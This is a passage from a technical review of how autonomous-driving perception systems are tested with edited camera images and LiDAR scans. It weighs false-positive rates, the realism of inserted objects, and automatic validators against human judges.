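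Testing was fast. Adding an object took about 0.6 seconds and recolouring a car took 0.1, while running a system on one image took between 0.6 and 3.4 seconds, depending on the system. At those speeds, making all 150,000 images takes about 19 hours, and running them through the five systems one after another takes about 13 days. The method was also still producing new tests. Fewer than 1% of the images were duplicates, and the count of significant and extreme failures was still rising at the end.

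### How many of the failures were false

Woodlief and colleagues inspected every image that caused a drop of 5 points or more, and a 10% sample of those that caused a moderate drop. All three judged whether each image conformed, and they counted the failure as a false positive if any one of them objected.

| System | Drop of 1–5 points | Drop of 5–10 points | Drop over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
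| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | none found |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | none found |

These are shares of reported failures. If each system's moderate-drop share applied to all its failures, 370 to 450 of the 1,210 reports would be false, or roughly a third. The estimate is a range because Woodlief and colleagues give exact failure counts for only two of the systems. Across all 750,000 runs, that would be about one false alarm in every 1,700 to 2,000 runs.

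For four of the five systems, the share is higher for significant drops than for moderate ones. This is weak evidence that large drops are more likely to involve impossible images, though the link is plausible because a badly flawed image is more likely to confuse a system badly. EfficientPS shows only a slight rise, and SDCNet's share falls from 42% to zero. The counts are also tiny. The rounded percentages for extreme drops fit a total of 20 only if EfficientPS had 15 or 17 of them, NVIDIA SemSeg two or four, and SDCNet one or three. A share of 67% in the middle column could be two images out of three. The five systems also ran on the same images, so one bad image can raise the share for several of them.

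Woodlief and colleagues suggest that developers with limited time could look at the largest drops first. If the pattern is real, for most of these systems those developers would be starting with the failures most likely to be false.

### Three reviewers and one objection

Woodlief and colleagues call the one-objection rule conservative, meaning it should, if anything, overstate the number of false positives. How much it overstates them depends on how well people can judge such pictures. In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) showed 102 people computer-generated city scenes and asked whether one lamppost's shadow was consistent with the others. Viewers recognised 75% of the correct scenes but only 46% of the incorrect ones.

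Suppose three people with exactly that ability judge each picture independently, and one objection is enough to reject it. They would catch 1 − 0.54³, or 84%, of the wrong shadows, compared with 46% for one person. They would also reject 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the correct ones, compared with 25% for one person. Woodlief and colleagues surely did better, because they knew the tool's usual mistakes and could concentrate on the added object. They also knew one another's standards, so their errors were probably less independent than the calculation assumes.

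Other biases lower the figure. The reviewers had built the tool, so they had a reason to find its images acceptable, and they seem to have been lenient about shadows. Woodlief and colleagues acknowledge that their review is inherently biased, and they published their code so that others can regenerate the images. A more convincing review would use outsiders and mix in unaltered photographs without telling the reviewers which were which. The share of unaltered photographs they rejected would then show how often they reject images by mistake.

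### The gap between two systems

NVIDIA SemSeg and EfficientPS had the highest and second-highest benchmark scores of the five systems, but also the most failures. Woodlief and colleagues take this as a hint that the best systems may be more brittle under certain conditions. EfficientPS had 477 failures and NVIDIA SemSeg had 211, but a much larger share of EfficientPS's failures were false positives.

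| System | Reported failures | Moderate-drop share judged false | Estimated false positives | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 211 | 11% | 23 | 188 |
| EfficientPS | 477 | 43% | 205 | 272 |

EfficientPS has 2.3 times as many failures as NVIDIA SemSeg before the correction and 1.4 times as many after it. False positives account for about two thirds of the original difference of 266 failures.

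The correction is rough because it assumes that larger drops have the same share of false positives as moderate ones. If 20 of NVIDIA SemSeg's failures were larger drops and 60% of those were false positives, its estimate would fall from 188 to 178. Sampling error is a bigger concern, since a 10% sample of the 211 failures is only 21 images, and 11% of those is about two false positives.

EfficientPS failed on roughly nine times as many impossible images as NVIDIA SemSeg did. Both systems ran on the same 150,000 images, so the image editing cannot explain the difference in false positives. This may be a weakness in EfficientPS, but it is not clear that it matters on a real road, where the scene contains no pasted-in cars.

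The same correction strengthens the hint about brittleness in one respect. The other three systems had 522 failures in total, an average of 174, not far below NVIDIA SemSeg's 211. Removing the estimated false positives lowers their average to between 101 and 125, compared with 188 for NVIDIA SemSeg. But five systems whose benchmark scores differ by only 2.1 points are too few to establish a trend. A strong system can also lose more under this measure, because a system that mislabelled a bus in the original photograph can't lose those points when a person is added in front of it.

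### Failures caused by the pasting

Looking at an image may not reveal why it caused a failure. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into others, including an elephant into a living room. As they moved the elephant across the picture, the object detector sometimes missed it or called it a chair, and also missed or relabelled objects that the elephant didn't touch. Across 29 photographs, a pasted object that covered none of the existing ones still changed the detector's results substantially at 4.5% of positions.

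Rosenfeld and colleagues offer several explanations. The training photographs may never have shown elephants and books together, the detector may use parts of the image well outside the object it is labelling, or the cut-out may have abrupt edges unlike any in the training photographs. The effect also appeared when they copied an object to another place in the same photograph, so strange combinations cannot be the only cause. Those copies still had cut-out edges, so the edges could still be a cause.

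When a person pasted in by semImFuzz makes a system mistake a bus for a train, the cause may be that the person hides part of the bus, as real people often do. But the cause may also be the edge of the cut-out, in which case the failure is a false positive that reviewers are unlikely to spot.

Wang and Su (2019) recognized in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* that poor blending affects predictions. Their tool, MetaOD, also pastes objects into photographs, but its oracle ignores the pasted object and checks only that the detector still finds everything it found before. The tool forbids overlap, so the new object never hides an old one. This sensible precaution removes the most obvious unfairness, but results from Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that a pasted edge can disturb the detection of other objects too.

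MetaOD reported failures on 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13%. In a preliminary experiment with 14,850 images for each method, pasting a bird close to an existing object caused 2,529 failures, compared with 1,454 for random positions. The difference could come from a real weakness in detecting objects in crowded scenes or from the detector's reaction to artificial edges nearby.

Wang and Su's evidence of realism does not help decide between them. They compared the directions of edges in each altered image and its original and found 98–99% agreement, compared with less than 50% for two random photographs. But an altered image is mostly unchanged from its original, so an image with a car pasted on a ceiling could score nearly as well. The tool also resizes each new object to the average size for its class in that picture, regardless of how far away the object is supposed to be.

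A control experiment would be more informative. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) replaces a real object in a driving scene with a generated version of the same object, based on a view of it from a different moment in the recording. The scene's meaning should stay the same, so any change in the detector's output comes from the insertion. The detector's confidence in correctly detected objects fell slightly, and the errors remained small. A tester could run a similar control with semImFuzz by replacing parked cars with pasted ones of the same size and position. If this alone produced nearly as many failures as adding new cars, most of the reported failures would be suspect.

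### A classifier that could not find the bad images

Woodlief and colleagues also tried to reject nonconforming images automatically. They trained a neural network on more than 48,000 images from Cityscapes and semImFuzz to tell the two sources apart. The network learned to do that, but it could not separate conforming images from nonconforming ones.

Much of this comes from the training labels. Every image from semImFuzz was labeled "generated", whether the added car looked perfect or floated above the road. A network that fully learned this task would reject every altered image, including the good ones. It might do so by detecting cut-out edges, which good and bad images share. To learn the distinction Woodlief and colleagues wanted, the network needed generated images that someone had labeled as conforming or nonconforming.

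They considered checking 24,000 generated images for this purpose but found it too expensive. They also suspect that a network would need far more data to work at the high resolution of driving cameras. Even if that is true, more data with the same labels would only have taught the network to make the same distinction better.

### Whether a false positive costs only seconds

Woodlief and colleagues defend their high false-positive shares by pointing out that 150,000 tests yield only a few hundred failures worth examining, and that recognising a nonconforming image takes a few seconds. That time estimate is hard to reconcile with their decision about the classifier. At five seconds each, one person could check 24,000 images in 33 hours, less than a normal working week. Either the team had very little time to spare, or careful judgement takes much longer than a few seconds.

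Experiments with ordinary viewers suggest that it does take longer. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) asked 707 people, with no time limit, whether photographs had been digitally altered. Half of the photographs had been. Viewers took a median of 30 seconds per photograph and got 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment with 659 people and new photographs, the median was 24 seconds and the accuracy 62%.

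Checking semImFuzz images should be easier, because the reviewer can know which object the program added and because many of the alterations in the experiments were subtle, such as whitened teeth. Faster answers tended to be more accurate, so a reviewer may well need only a glance to reject an image with a car on top of a dog walker.

At 30 seconds each, one person could review all 884 images in about seven and a half hours, so the reply is convincing on time. It is weaker on accuracy, because a reviewer who only glances at each image is more likely to dismiss a real failure, which is what the test was meant to find. Repairing an impossible image and running it again to check whether it exposed a real fault also takes more than a few seconds.

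### Novelty, cost and conformity

Every check in semImFuzz rules out some possible tests to make the remaining ones more realistic. If the vanishing points of the 3,433 photographs were spread evenly over the frame, an object would match about 858 photographs when the program compares quarters of the frame. With a grid of 64 cells, it would match only 54, and the brightness check would then remove most of those. The finer grid would also make the search take longer. Searching already accounts for much of the running time, since recolouring, which has no such checks, takes less than a fifth of the time.

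Removing or moving objects realistically was harder. Woodlief and colleagues tried to remove a car by having a neural network fill in the road behind it, but this left smears and odd lighting where the car had been. Larger holes gave worse results, and the filled-in area had no labels. Methods for moving an object could shift it by only a few metres or degrees. A simulator can make all of these changes easily, but someone has to build its world first.

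Newer tools have relaxed some of these limits. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) places a new object using a three-dimensional box, which sets its distance and scale in both the camera image and the laser scan. *R3D2* (2025) adds the shadows and lighting that semImFuzz left out, and *DriveWeaver* (2026) inserts vehicles into video. These tools could remove the most common faults in Woodlief and colleagues' images, though generated cars still need checking. *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems* (Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum, 2023) works with laser scans instead.

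How strict the checks should be depends on the purpose of the tests. Suppose loose checks yield 1,000 reported failures, of which 40% are false, and strict checks yield 500, of which 20% are false. With the strict checks, a reviewer has 300 fewer false positives to dismiss, which saves two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. But the strict checks find only 400 real failures instead of 600. A developer looking for faults to repair should probably use the loose checks and accept the extra work. Someone comparing two systems has more reason to prefer the strict checks, because the number of false positives can differ greatly between systems, as it did between EfficientPS and NVIDIA SemSeg.

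## Changed LiDAR scans and combined sensor data

A laser scan has no shadows or glare for a tester to get wrong, so it avoids several of the faults that spoiled the pasted photographs. But its geometry is hard to edit correctly. Every point comes from a pulse of light sent in a known direction, so an edit that ignores this, even one that adds only a few stray points, produces a scan that no sensor could have recorded.

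### Stray points and missing pedestrians

In March 2018, Zhou and Sun told Baidu that stray laser points could make obstacles disappear from the output of its Apollo software. Apollo uses a detailed map to find the region of interest (the road surface and junctions where a car can drive) and discards every laser point outside it. A neural network then detects obstacles among the remaining points, and a further step draws boxes around them.

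The test relies on this design. Let A be a recorded scan and A′ the same scan with a few random points added outside the region of interest. If O and O′ are the sets of obstacles that Apollo finds in the two scans, then

O ⊆ O′

In Zhou and Sun's example, a small insect 100 metres away should not stop the car from detecting a pedestrian in front of it.

The tests ran in three series, each using 1,000 scans that Baidu's engineers had recorded. Every added point had a random height and intensity (the strength of the returning light). A scan normally held more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was less than 1% of the scan.

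| Points added | Scans in which Apollo found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 |

Adding ten points to one scan was enough to make the system stop detecting a pedestrian, and adding 1,000 points to another made it stop detecting three cars. Apollo's team replied, "It might happen," and suggested training the network on altered data.

Zhou and Sun compared the number of obstacles before and after adding points, not the obstacles themselves. This misses some violations, because Apollo could stop detecting a pedestrian, gain a phantom detection (an object that isn't there) and keep the same count. The relation can also produce false positives, since it treats Apollo's first output as correct. If the extra points make a phantom detection vanish, the output has improved but the test reports a failure.

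The tests also had no control for variation between runs. Each series ran every scan once without the added points and once with them. If Apollo's output varies between runs on the same scan, that variation could account for some of the 27 failures at ten points, but not for the rise to 335.

### How a laser scan forms

A LiDAR sensor sends out a short pulse of light and times its return. Light takes about 133 nanoseconds to reach an object 20 metres away and come back. The sensor uses this time to calculate the distance, then combines it with the direction of the beam to locate one point in space. Baidu's scans came from a Velodyne HDL-64E, which has 64 lasers at different vertical angles and spins to cover the full circle. It makes roughly ten scans a second, recording more than a million points in that time.

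A beam normally stops at the first solid surface, so a tester who adds a car to a scan must also remove the points behind it. A car 1.8 metres wide and 15 metres away hides a strip about 3.6 metres wide at 30 metres. If the old points stay, the scan shows a wall behind the car as if the car were transparent.

Some double returns are real, however. *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, 2023) lists them among the features of real scans that simple simulation leaves out. The self-driving company Waabi explains on the study's project page that a laser beam widens as it travels. Part of the beam can therefore hit the edge of a car while the rest continues to the wall. This can explain a few double returns around a car's outline, but not hundreds across its body.

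The added car must also have the right number of points. Beams spread out with distance, so the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. Suppose the HDL-64E's beams are evenly spaced over its vertical field of 26.8° and a full scan has 100,000 points. The back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high then receives about this many:

| Distance | Points on the car |
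|---|---|
| 10 m | 900 |
| 20 m | 230 |
| 40 m | 57 |
| 80 m | 14 |

A car copied from 10 metres away to 40 metres would have about sixteen times too many points. The exact ratio depends on the sensor, because many simulators use evenly spaced beams and most real sensors don't.

Intensity is harder to get right because it depends on colour, material, distance and the angle of the beam. A number plate returns much more light than the black bumper around it. Very reflective objects such as traffic signs can also cause what Waabi calls blooming, where the bright return extends beyond the object's real outline. An inserted car with uniform intensity would be unrealistic input for any detector that uses intensity.

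### Could the stray points have been real?

Zhou and Sun argue that the added points could represent small particles in the air or noise from the sensor. Stray points do occur, and Manivasagam says a realistic simulation needs to include them. But Zhou and Sun scattered their points at random through the space around the road, whereas noisy points tend to occur at thin structures and highly reflective surfaces, according to Waabi.

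Many of those positions were probably impossible. A random point is unlikely to lie exactly on one of the sensor's beams, and it may be behind a building, where the sensor's light couldn't reach. Even a point in open air requires adjusting the scan, because a particle that reflects a pulse may block the usual return from the surface behind it.

Whether the added points could have existed matters less than it would for a pasted car. Under Baidu's specification, Apollo should discard all points outside the region of interest before it looks for obstacles. If adding such points changes what Apollo finds on the road, the software is not working as specified, and the test has found a fault even with a nonconforming input.

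The impossible positions affect the failure rate. Zhou and Sun write that ten random points could make the car miss an obstacle with a probability of 2.7%. That probability is specific to their way of scattering points, and nobody knows how often real dust or noise would have the same effect. They also left out Apollo's tracker, which follows obstacles from one scan to the next and might have kept track of an obstacle that went undetected for a tenth of a second.

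To get a realistic failure rate, a tester could pick beams that the sensor actually fired and replace their returns with nearer ones. The tester could decide where and how often to do this based on stray points in real recordings.

### Adding objects without breaking the geometry

Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum extended semantic changes to LiDAR scans, again editing the expected answer along with the recording. Each edit must preserve certain properties of real scans, which they call realism invariants. Within those limits, they look for scenes that are rare in existing collections.

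As a simple geometric example of an invariant, suppose a scan contains a car 20 metres ahead. A tester can rotate the car's points around the sensor's vertical axis so that it appears in another direction. Because the distance is unchanged, the car still has about the right number of points. The same side still faces the sensor, and the recorded intensities remain plausible. The tester then has to remove any points the car now hides and make sure the car stands on the ground.

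The invariant also limits where the tester can place the car. The car's heading turns with its position, so a car that was driving straight ahead faces sideways after a quarter turn. That could happen at a junction but would be odd halfway along a street. To put the car at 40 metres instead, the tester would have to remove some of its points and weaken the returns from the rest.

Christian and colleagues generated more than 50,000 test inputs for five leading LiDAR systems. They report errors that could have consequences on the road, and a low rate of false positives. There is good reason to expect fewer impossible inputs with scans than with photographs, because much of what makes a scan possible can be calculated. A program can check whether points lie on the sensor's beams, whether any show through a solid object, and whether an object's point density suits its distance. There is no comparable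 calculation for checking the light on a car pasted into a photograph.

People are a weaker safeguard here because few have experience judging point clouds by eye. A reviewer may notice a car floating above the road but not one with twice as many points as it should have. A low false-positive count is therefore more convincing when it comes from mechanical checks as well as visual ones. Other researchers can add such checks themselves, because the tool is available with versions of all the systems tested, according to *Artifact* (2023), the description of the study's public software release.

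Another way to get realistic points is to record the added objects with a real sensor. *Point Cloud Recombination* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2025) combines real scans with separate recordings of human-like robotic targets, using 3D surface models to work out what hides what. The intensities and noise are then measured, but somebody has to build and scan the targets. A tester can get many more shapes from a library of computer models, but the sensor's response then has to be simulated.

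### A car that both sensors can see

Many cars combine LiDAR with cameras, so an added object has to appear in both recordings in the same position and orientation. *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces MultiTest, which does this by inserting computer models of cars into matching pairs of photographs and laser scans from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset.

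1. **Find a place.** A segmentation network picks out the laser points that belong to the road. MultiTest builds a surface from them and chooses a position and heading on it. An earlier approach fitted a flat plane to the ground, which could include pavements and central reservations.
2. **Check for collisions.** The program draws a three-dimensional box around the new car and rejects the position if the box overlaps anything already in the scan.
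3. **Make the laser points.** It traces each beam from a virtual sensor with the real sensor's settings and records where the beam first hits the car. It then drops a small share of the points and adds random noise to the rest.
4. **Make the picture.** A virtual camera with the real camera's settings photographs the same model in the same position. Another network adjusts the car's colours to suit the scene.
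5. **Deal with overlap.** The program removes the laser points behind the new car and lets the car cover only those parts of the picture that are farther away.

MultiTest orders objects in the picture from near to far by the distance to each object's centre. This can fail for long vehicles, because the middle of a lorry may be farther away than the new car even though the lorry's near end should hide part of the car.

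In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) used an industrial method for listing hazards to analyse LiDAR and found that it shares many risk factors with cameras, including transparency. A simulator that treats a windscreen as solid will put laser points on the glass, whereas much of a real pulse passes through and reflects off the seats.

To check whether the two recordings agree, Gao and colleagues projected the inserted car's three-dimensional box onto the photograph and compared it with the car's box there. They scored the match by intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area covered, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did for SegFormer. Gao and colleagues also measured the distance between the statistics of the generated images and scans and those of real ones. A lower distance means a closer resemblance.

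| Method | Distance from real images | Distance from real scans | Camera–LiDAR agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTest | 86.89 | 88.87 | 0.82 |
| MultiTest with random positions | 91.34 | 111.14 | 0.83 |
| Copied cars with MultiTest's positions | 107.62 | 115.62 | 0.30 |
| Separate camera and LiDAR tools | 65.57 | 133.61 | 0.01 |

The separate tools had the best image score, although the car in the photograph was almost never in the same place as the car in the scan. Nearly all of those tests therefore showed impossible scenes to a system that uses both sensors. The image score does not measure this because it is calculated for one sensor at a time. Tools that change less also get better scores. The separate camera tool added only one object per picture, and MultiTest's score improved to 62.53 when it did the same.

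Placing objects at random positions barely affected the agreement score either, because a car wrongly placed inside a hedge can still be in the same position in both recordings. These scores show that MultiTest avoids one way of creating false positives, but they don't measure how many of its reported failures are still false.

### Several vehicles looking at the same street

Some driving systems share sensor data between vehicles, so that one can warn another about a pedestrian it cannot see. V2XGen, described by Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, tests systems of this kind with laser scans from two or more vehicles. ("V2X" is short for "vehicle-to-everything".)

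A car added to the scene must appear at one place in the world but look different from each vehicle. V2XGen sets the car's position in a shared coordinate system and converts it to each vehicle's own coordinates through a known rotation and shift. It then simulates each LiDAR separately. For each viewpoint, it removes the background points that the added car hides and the parts of the added car that existing objects hide.

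| Change | How V2XGen makes it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a car | Simulates it in every vehicle's scan | On the road from every viewpoint; no collision; less than 90% hidden from at least one cooperating vehicle |
| Delete a vehicle | Removes its points and fills the gap | Not a vehicle that is sharing its data |
| Resize | Deletes it and inserts one of another size | Each dimension 90–110% of the original |
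| Rotate | Deletes it and inserts it at an angle | 5–30° either way |
| Move | Deletes it and inserts it elsewhere | New position on the road |

Deleting a vehicle means inventing some data, because the sensor never recorded what was behind it. V2XGen extends the road surface into the gap. If the vehicle had partly hidden another object, the program puts a model of the same size there and simulates the missing points. The result may not match what was there, but it can still conform. The risk is that the filled-in part doesn't fit the rest, for example if a real car is given the back of a different model.

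Guo and colleagues point out that real vehicles only estimate their positions relative to one another, with some error. A real car's points would therefore be slightly out of line when the scans are combined. V2XGen inserts a car into every scan using the same conversions that the system may then use to combine the scans, so the inserted car's points line up almost perfectly. This could make the car too easy to detect, and tests with inserted cars may therefore miss faults that position errors cause.

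Every edit also makes the scans less like real ones. Guo and colleagues measured how far edited scans were from real scans after one, two and three edits, and compared V2XGen with a combination of tools designed for single vehicles. The figures are averages over nine driving scenarios for each of two datasets.

| Edits | V2XGen, V2V4Real data | Single-vehicle tools, V2V4Real data | V2XGen, V2X-Real data | Single-vehicle tools, V2X-Real data |
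|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186.6 | 199.5 | 24.7 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 204.9 | 239.2 | 45.9 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 232.2 | 281.2 | 65.6 | 79.8 |

On the V2X-Real data, V2XGen's scans after three edits exceed the distance that the cruder tools' scans reach after one. Better simulation allows more novelty for the same loss of realism, but the loss still accumulates. In a separate study, 22 people with computer science backgrounds preferred V2XGen's scans to the alternative for all five changes, though scans can be better than the alternative without being realistic.

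### Throwing out bad scenes

MultiTest and V2XGen both discard or excuse cases in which it would be unfair to expect the system to detect an object. If an inserted car hides more than 90% of another object, MultiTest no longer requires the system to find that object. V2XGen requires the inserted car itself to be less than 90% hidden from at least one cooperating vehicle.

A fixed limit on the percentage of a car that is hidden is a rough guide to what a sensor can detect. By the earlier estimate, a car that is 90% hidden still has about 23 visible points at 20 metres, but only one or two at 80 metres. A system could reasonably miss the distant car, even if it were only 80% hidden. A minimum number of visible points would be fairer, and the program has already calculated which points are visible.

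V2XGen also checks, after each change, that at least one vehicle's detector can find the altered object on its own. If none can, the program discards the scene and tries again. This rule is well suited to testing cooperation, because if the combined system misses a car that one vehicle can detect alone, the fault probably lies in how the system combined the data.

However, the detectors may all miss an object either because it is badly simulated or because it is a realistic car in a difficult position. Under this rule, V2XGen discards the object in either case, so it cannot find faults that all the single-vehicle detectors share. The rule may also let through an impossible object, such as a car with too many points, if a detector still detects it.

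### When a box moves slightly

The expected output after adding a car is the old output plus one box. If D(m) is the set of boxes the system reports for a scene m, and m′ is the same scene with a car in box b, strict equality would require

D(m′) = D(m) ∪ {b}

For a deleted car, the right-hand side would be D(m) without b. Both teams warn that strict equality would produce many false positives, because reported boxes shift slightly when anything in the scene changes. They replace it with a looser criterion based on average precision, which measures how many of the real objects a detector finds and how many of its reported boxes are correct. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the expected box is above 0.5.

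Suppose the expected box, seen from above, is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the system reports the same box 0.2 metres too far forward. The two boxes share an area of 3.8 × 2 = 7.6 square metres. Together they cover 8 + 8 − 7.6 = 8.4 square metres, so the IoU is 7.6/8.4, or 0.90.

| Shift of the box | IoU | Strict equality | IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m forward | 0.90 | False positive | Passes |
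| 1.0 m forward | 0.60 | Reported | Passes |
| 1.5 m forward | 0.45 | Reported | Reported |
| 0.7 m sideways | 0.48 | Reported | Reported |

The looser rule removes the false positive, but it also accepts a box that places a car a metre farther away than it is, which may matter when braking. A box a metre too near would get the same score because the rule, like DeepTest's λ rule for steering angles, measures the size of an error and not its danger. The rule is also stricter for small objects, so a square box 0.6 metres wide around a pedestrian fails after a shift of only 0.2 metres.

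MultiTest and V2XGen would classify some of these errors differently. If the predicted box is 1.5 metres off, MultiTest counts a location error. It reports a missing object only when no predicted box touches the real one. V2XGen would count the same box as a failure to perceive a hidden object if the car was partly out of view, or a distant object if the car was more than 50 metres away. V2XGen's totals therefore include cars that the system detected but placed inaccurately.

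Both tools also count errors against ground truth, so their totals can include errors that already occurred on the original recordings. Those errors are real, but they are not evidence that the added car caused a problem.

### Searching for failures can select bad scenes

Neither tool chooses its tests purely at random. MultiTest keeps an insertion only if it raises a score that measures how serious the system's errors are, giving more weight to missed objects close to the car. Starting from 200 recorded scenes, this search lowered average precision for three-dimensional detection by 22.8 points on average, compared with 8.9 points for random insertion. The average number of missed objects rose from 72 to 108.

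V2XGen generates a large set of scenes and keeps the 10% or 15% with the highest scores. On the V2V4Real recordings, the selected scenes revealed 1,656 errors involving partly hidden objects in the V2VNet system, compared with 482 for a random selection.

This kind of search is efficient, but it can collect impossible scenes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenes are impossible, and 25 of those confuse the system badly enough to rank among the 100 highest scores. A tester who keeps the top 100 gets a set that is 25% impossible, compared with about 5% for a random selection. The share rises only because the search selects scenes on which the system did badly, whether or not they are possible.

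Guo and colleagues looked for signs of this problem by comparing realism with performance. For all six systems, they found a significant negative correlation between average precision and a scene's distance from real scans. They conclude that there is no evidence that unrealistic changes systematically reduce performance.

Their result suggests the opposite. A greater distance means less realistic data, so the negative correlation means that the systems did worse on less realistic scenes, as one would expect if simulation errors caused some of the failures. It doesn't prove that they did, because scenes with more edits are less realistic and probably also more difficult. Comparing scenes with the same number and type of edits would give a better answer.

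Gains from retraining also don't establish whether the reported failures were real or false positives. Gao and colleagues improved average precision by 24% on average by training systems on some of MultiTest's scenes, and the AttFusion system's score rose from 62.6 to 74.0 after training on V2XGen's scenes. But both teams measured these gains on the same kind of altered data they had used for training, as Tian and colleagues did with their artificial fog.

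### Staying within the sensor's own error

A tester can avoid most of these doubts by making changes no larger than the sensor's normal errors. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, moved laser points by less than 2 centimetres, within the sensor's built-in inaccuracy. They tested five models, including one from Apollo, and found that removing as few as two points could make detection worse.

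Their later paper, *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, presents a testing framework called SORBET. Its limits on changes to the scans come from sensor specifications and from research on how well LiDAR captures objects of different colours and materials. Some changes imitate general sensor noise, and others apply to particular obstacles.

The expected answer is almost always clear when the changes are this small. A car whose points have moved by 2 centimetres is still a car in almost the same place, and nothing new hides it. If the system misses it, the tester has much stronger evidence of a fault than if the system had missed a pasted or simulated car.

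Shifts within the sensor's specification can still produce unrealistic scans. The recording already contains the sensor's own errors, so a point that was 2 centimetres too far away could end up 4 centimetres out after the test adds its error. Timing errors move points along the beam, so a program that shifts them sideways imitates a different kind of fault. Finally, shifts that are each possible can form an extremely unlikely pattern. If a search chose the worst direction for every point on a pedestrian, the result would be within the specification but might never occur in practice.

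Small changes are also most likely to affect objects that the system only just detects. If it reports objects with a confidence above 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough for it to stop reporting a car. This is a real weakness, but the system may detect the car again in the next scan, a tenth of a second later. A tester would have to add the noise to many successive scans and measure how long the car stays undetected to judge how serious the weakness is.

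These tests add very little novelty because the altered scan shows the same street with the same objects. But they could make insertion tests more reliable by showing how far a system's boxes move when nothing important has changed. If 99% of boxes move less than 15 centimetres under normal noise, a tester could set the tolerance just above 15 centimetres instead of accepting everything with an IoU above 0.5. The tolerance would need an upper limit, because otherwise the least stable systems would be tested least strictly.

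## Automatic validators compared with human judges

Edits large enough to create new scenes often produce impossible ones. Woodlief and colleagues tried to train a network to reject the impossible scenes among their own images, but failed. Other researchers have built general-purpose validators, which can be used without knowing how the editing tool works. Most of these measure how closely a new input resembles the system's training data.

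### Scoring an image by its familiarity

A function that computes square roots can check for a negative number and return an error. A neural network trained to read digits has no such check, and it returns a digit for any image of the right size, even a photograph of a shoe. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, supplied the missing check with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them. It works in four steps:

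1. Train the autoencoder on the same images as the system under test.
2. Pass a new image x through it. The encoder reduces x to a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list, giving a mean μ̂ and a spread σ̂ for every pixel.
3. Calculate the reconstruction probability p(x | μ̂, σ̂), which is how likely the original pixels are under the decoder's output. Simpler versions use the reconstruction error, the difference between the image and its copy.
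4. Accept the image if the probability is at least α, and reject it otherwise.

The short list cannot hold every pixel, so the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in its training images. It therefore tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

A validator can err by accepting an invalid test or rejecting a valid one. Dola and colleagues chose the threshold α that best balanced these two errors on a set of valid and invalid images. For a validator of house numbers, the valid images were genuine house numbers and the invalid ones were photographs of animals and vehicles. With the chosen threshold, the validator accepted 6.2% of the invalid images and rejected 2.4% of the valid ones. For handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the invalid images, the figures were 1.4% and 0.3%.

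Dola and colleagues ran this validator on the output of three well-known test generators and found that 42% of the tests were invalid on average. All of DeepConcolic's tests were invalid. Invalid tests also inflated a common measure of thoroughness, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. In one comparison, 100 valid tests activated 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid tests raised this to 81%.

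These counts depend heavily on the validator. Dola and colleagues repeated the work with PixelCNN++, a different model of the training data. Both validators separated digits from clothing almost perfectly. But of the tests that the generator DLFuzz made for one digit classifier, the autoencoder rejected less than 1% and PixelCNN++ rejected all of them, and nobody asked human judges which validator was right.

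Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's score to a test generator's search objective, and the generator then produced 5.6 times as many valid digit tests and 1.6 times as many valid house-number tests. But they used the same autoencoder to determine which tests were valid, so the result shows only that a search can find tests that the autoencoder classifies as valid.

### Asking people about the same images

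In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to judge whether generated inputs were valid. They tested image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, rather than vehicles. None of the images came from a driving dataset, so the study is evidence about validators in general.

The study compared five test generators. DeepXplore adds visible patches to an image or changes its lighting, while DLFuzz adds faint noise to the pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values of a network that generates images. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and bends its curves. Each generator made 100 tests from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 100 from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. All except DeepJanus, which could not represent a photograph as a drawing, also made 20 from ImageNet-1K,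 a large collection of photographs. The expected answer was always "5" or "pizza", and the classifier had given a different answer on all 1,080 images, so the results are shares of reported failures.

Two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers looked at each image and either chose a class or said that it showed nothing of the right kind. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed about validity, which left 914. They counted an image as valid if people could confidently label it, which is a different standard from conformity. A car floating above a road would be valid, because people can see that it is a car, and a genuine photograph of fog too thick to see through would be invalid.

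They compared these judgements with those of two validators, the one from Dola and colleagues, which they call DAIV, and SelfOracle, which its developers had designed to warn a driving system about unfamiliar images. SelfOracle also uses an autoencoder but needs no invalid examples. It fits a statistical curve to the reconstruction errors of the training images and sets the threshold to reject a chosen fraction of them, here 0.01%.

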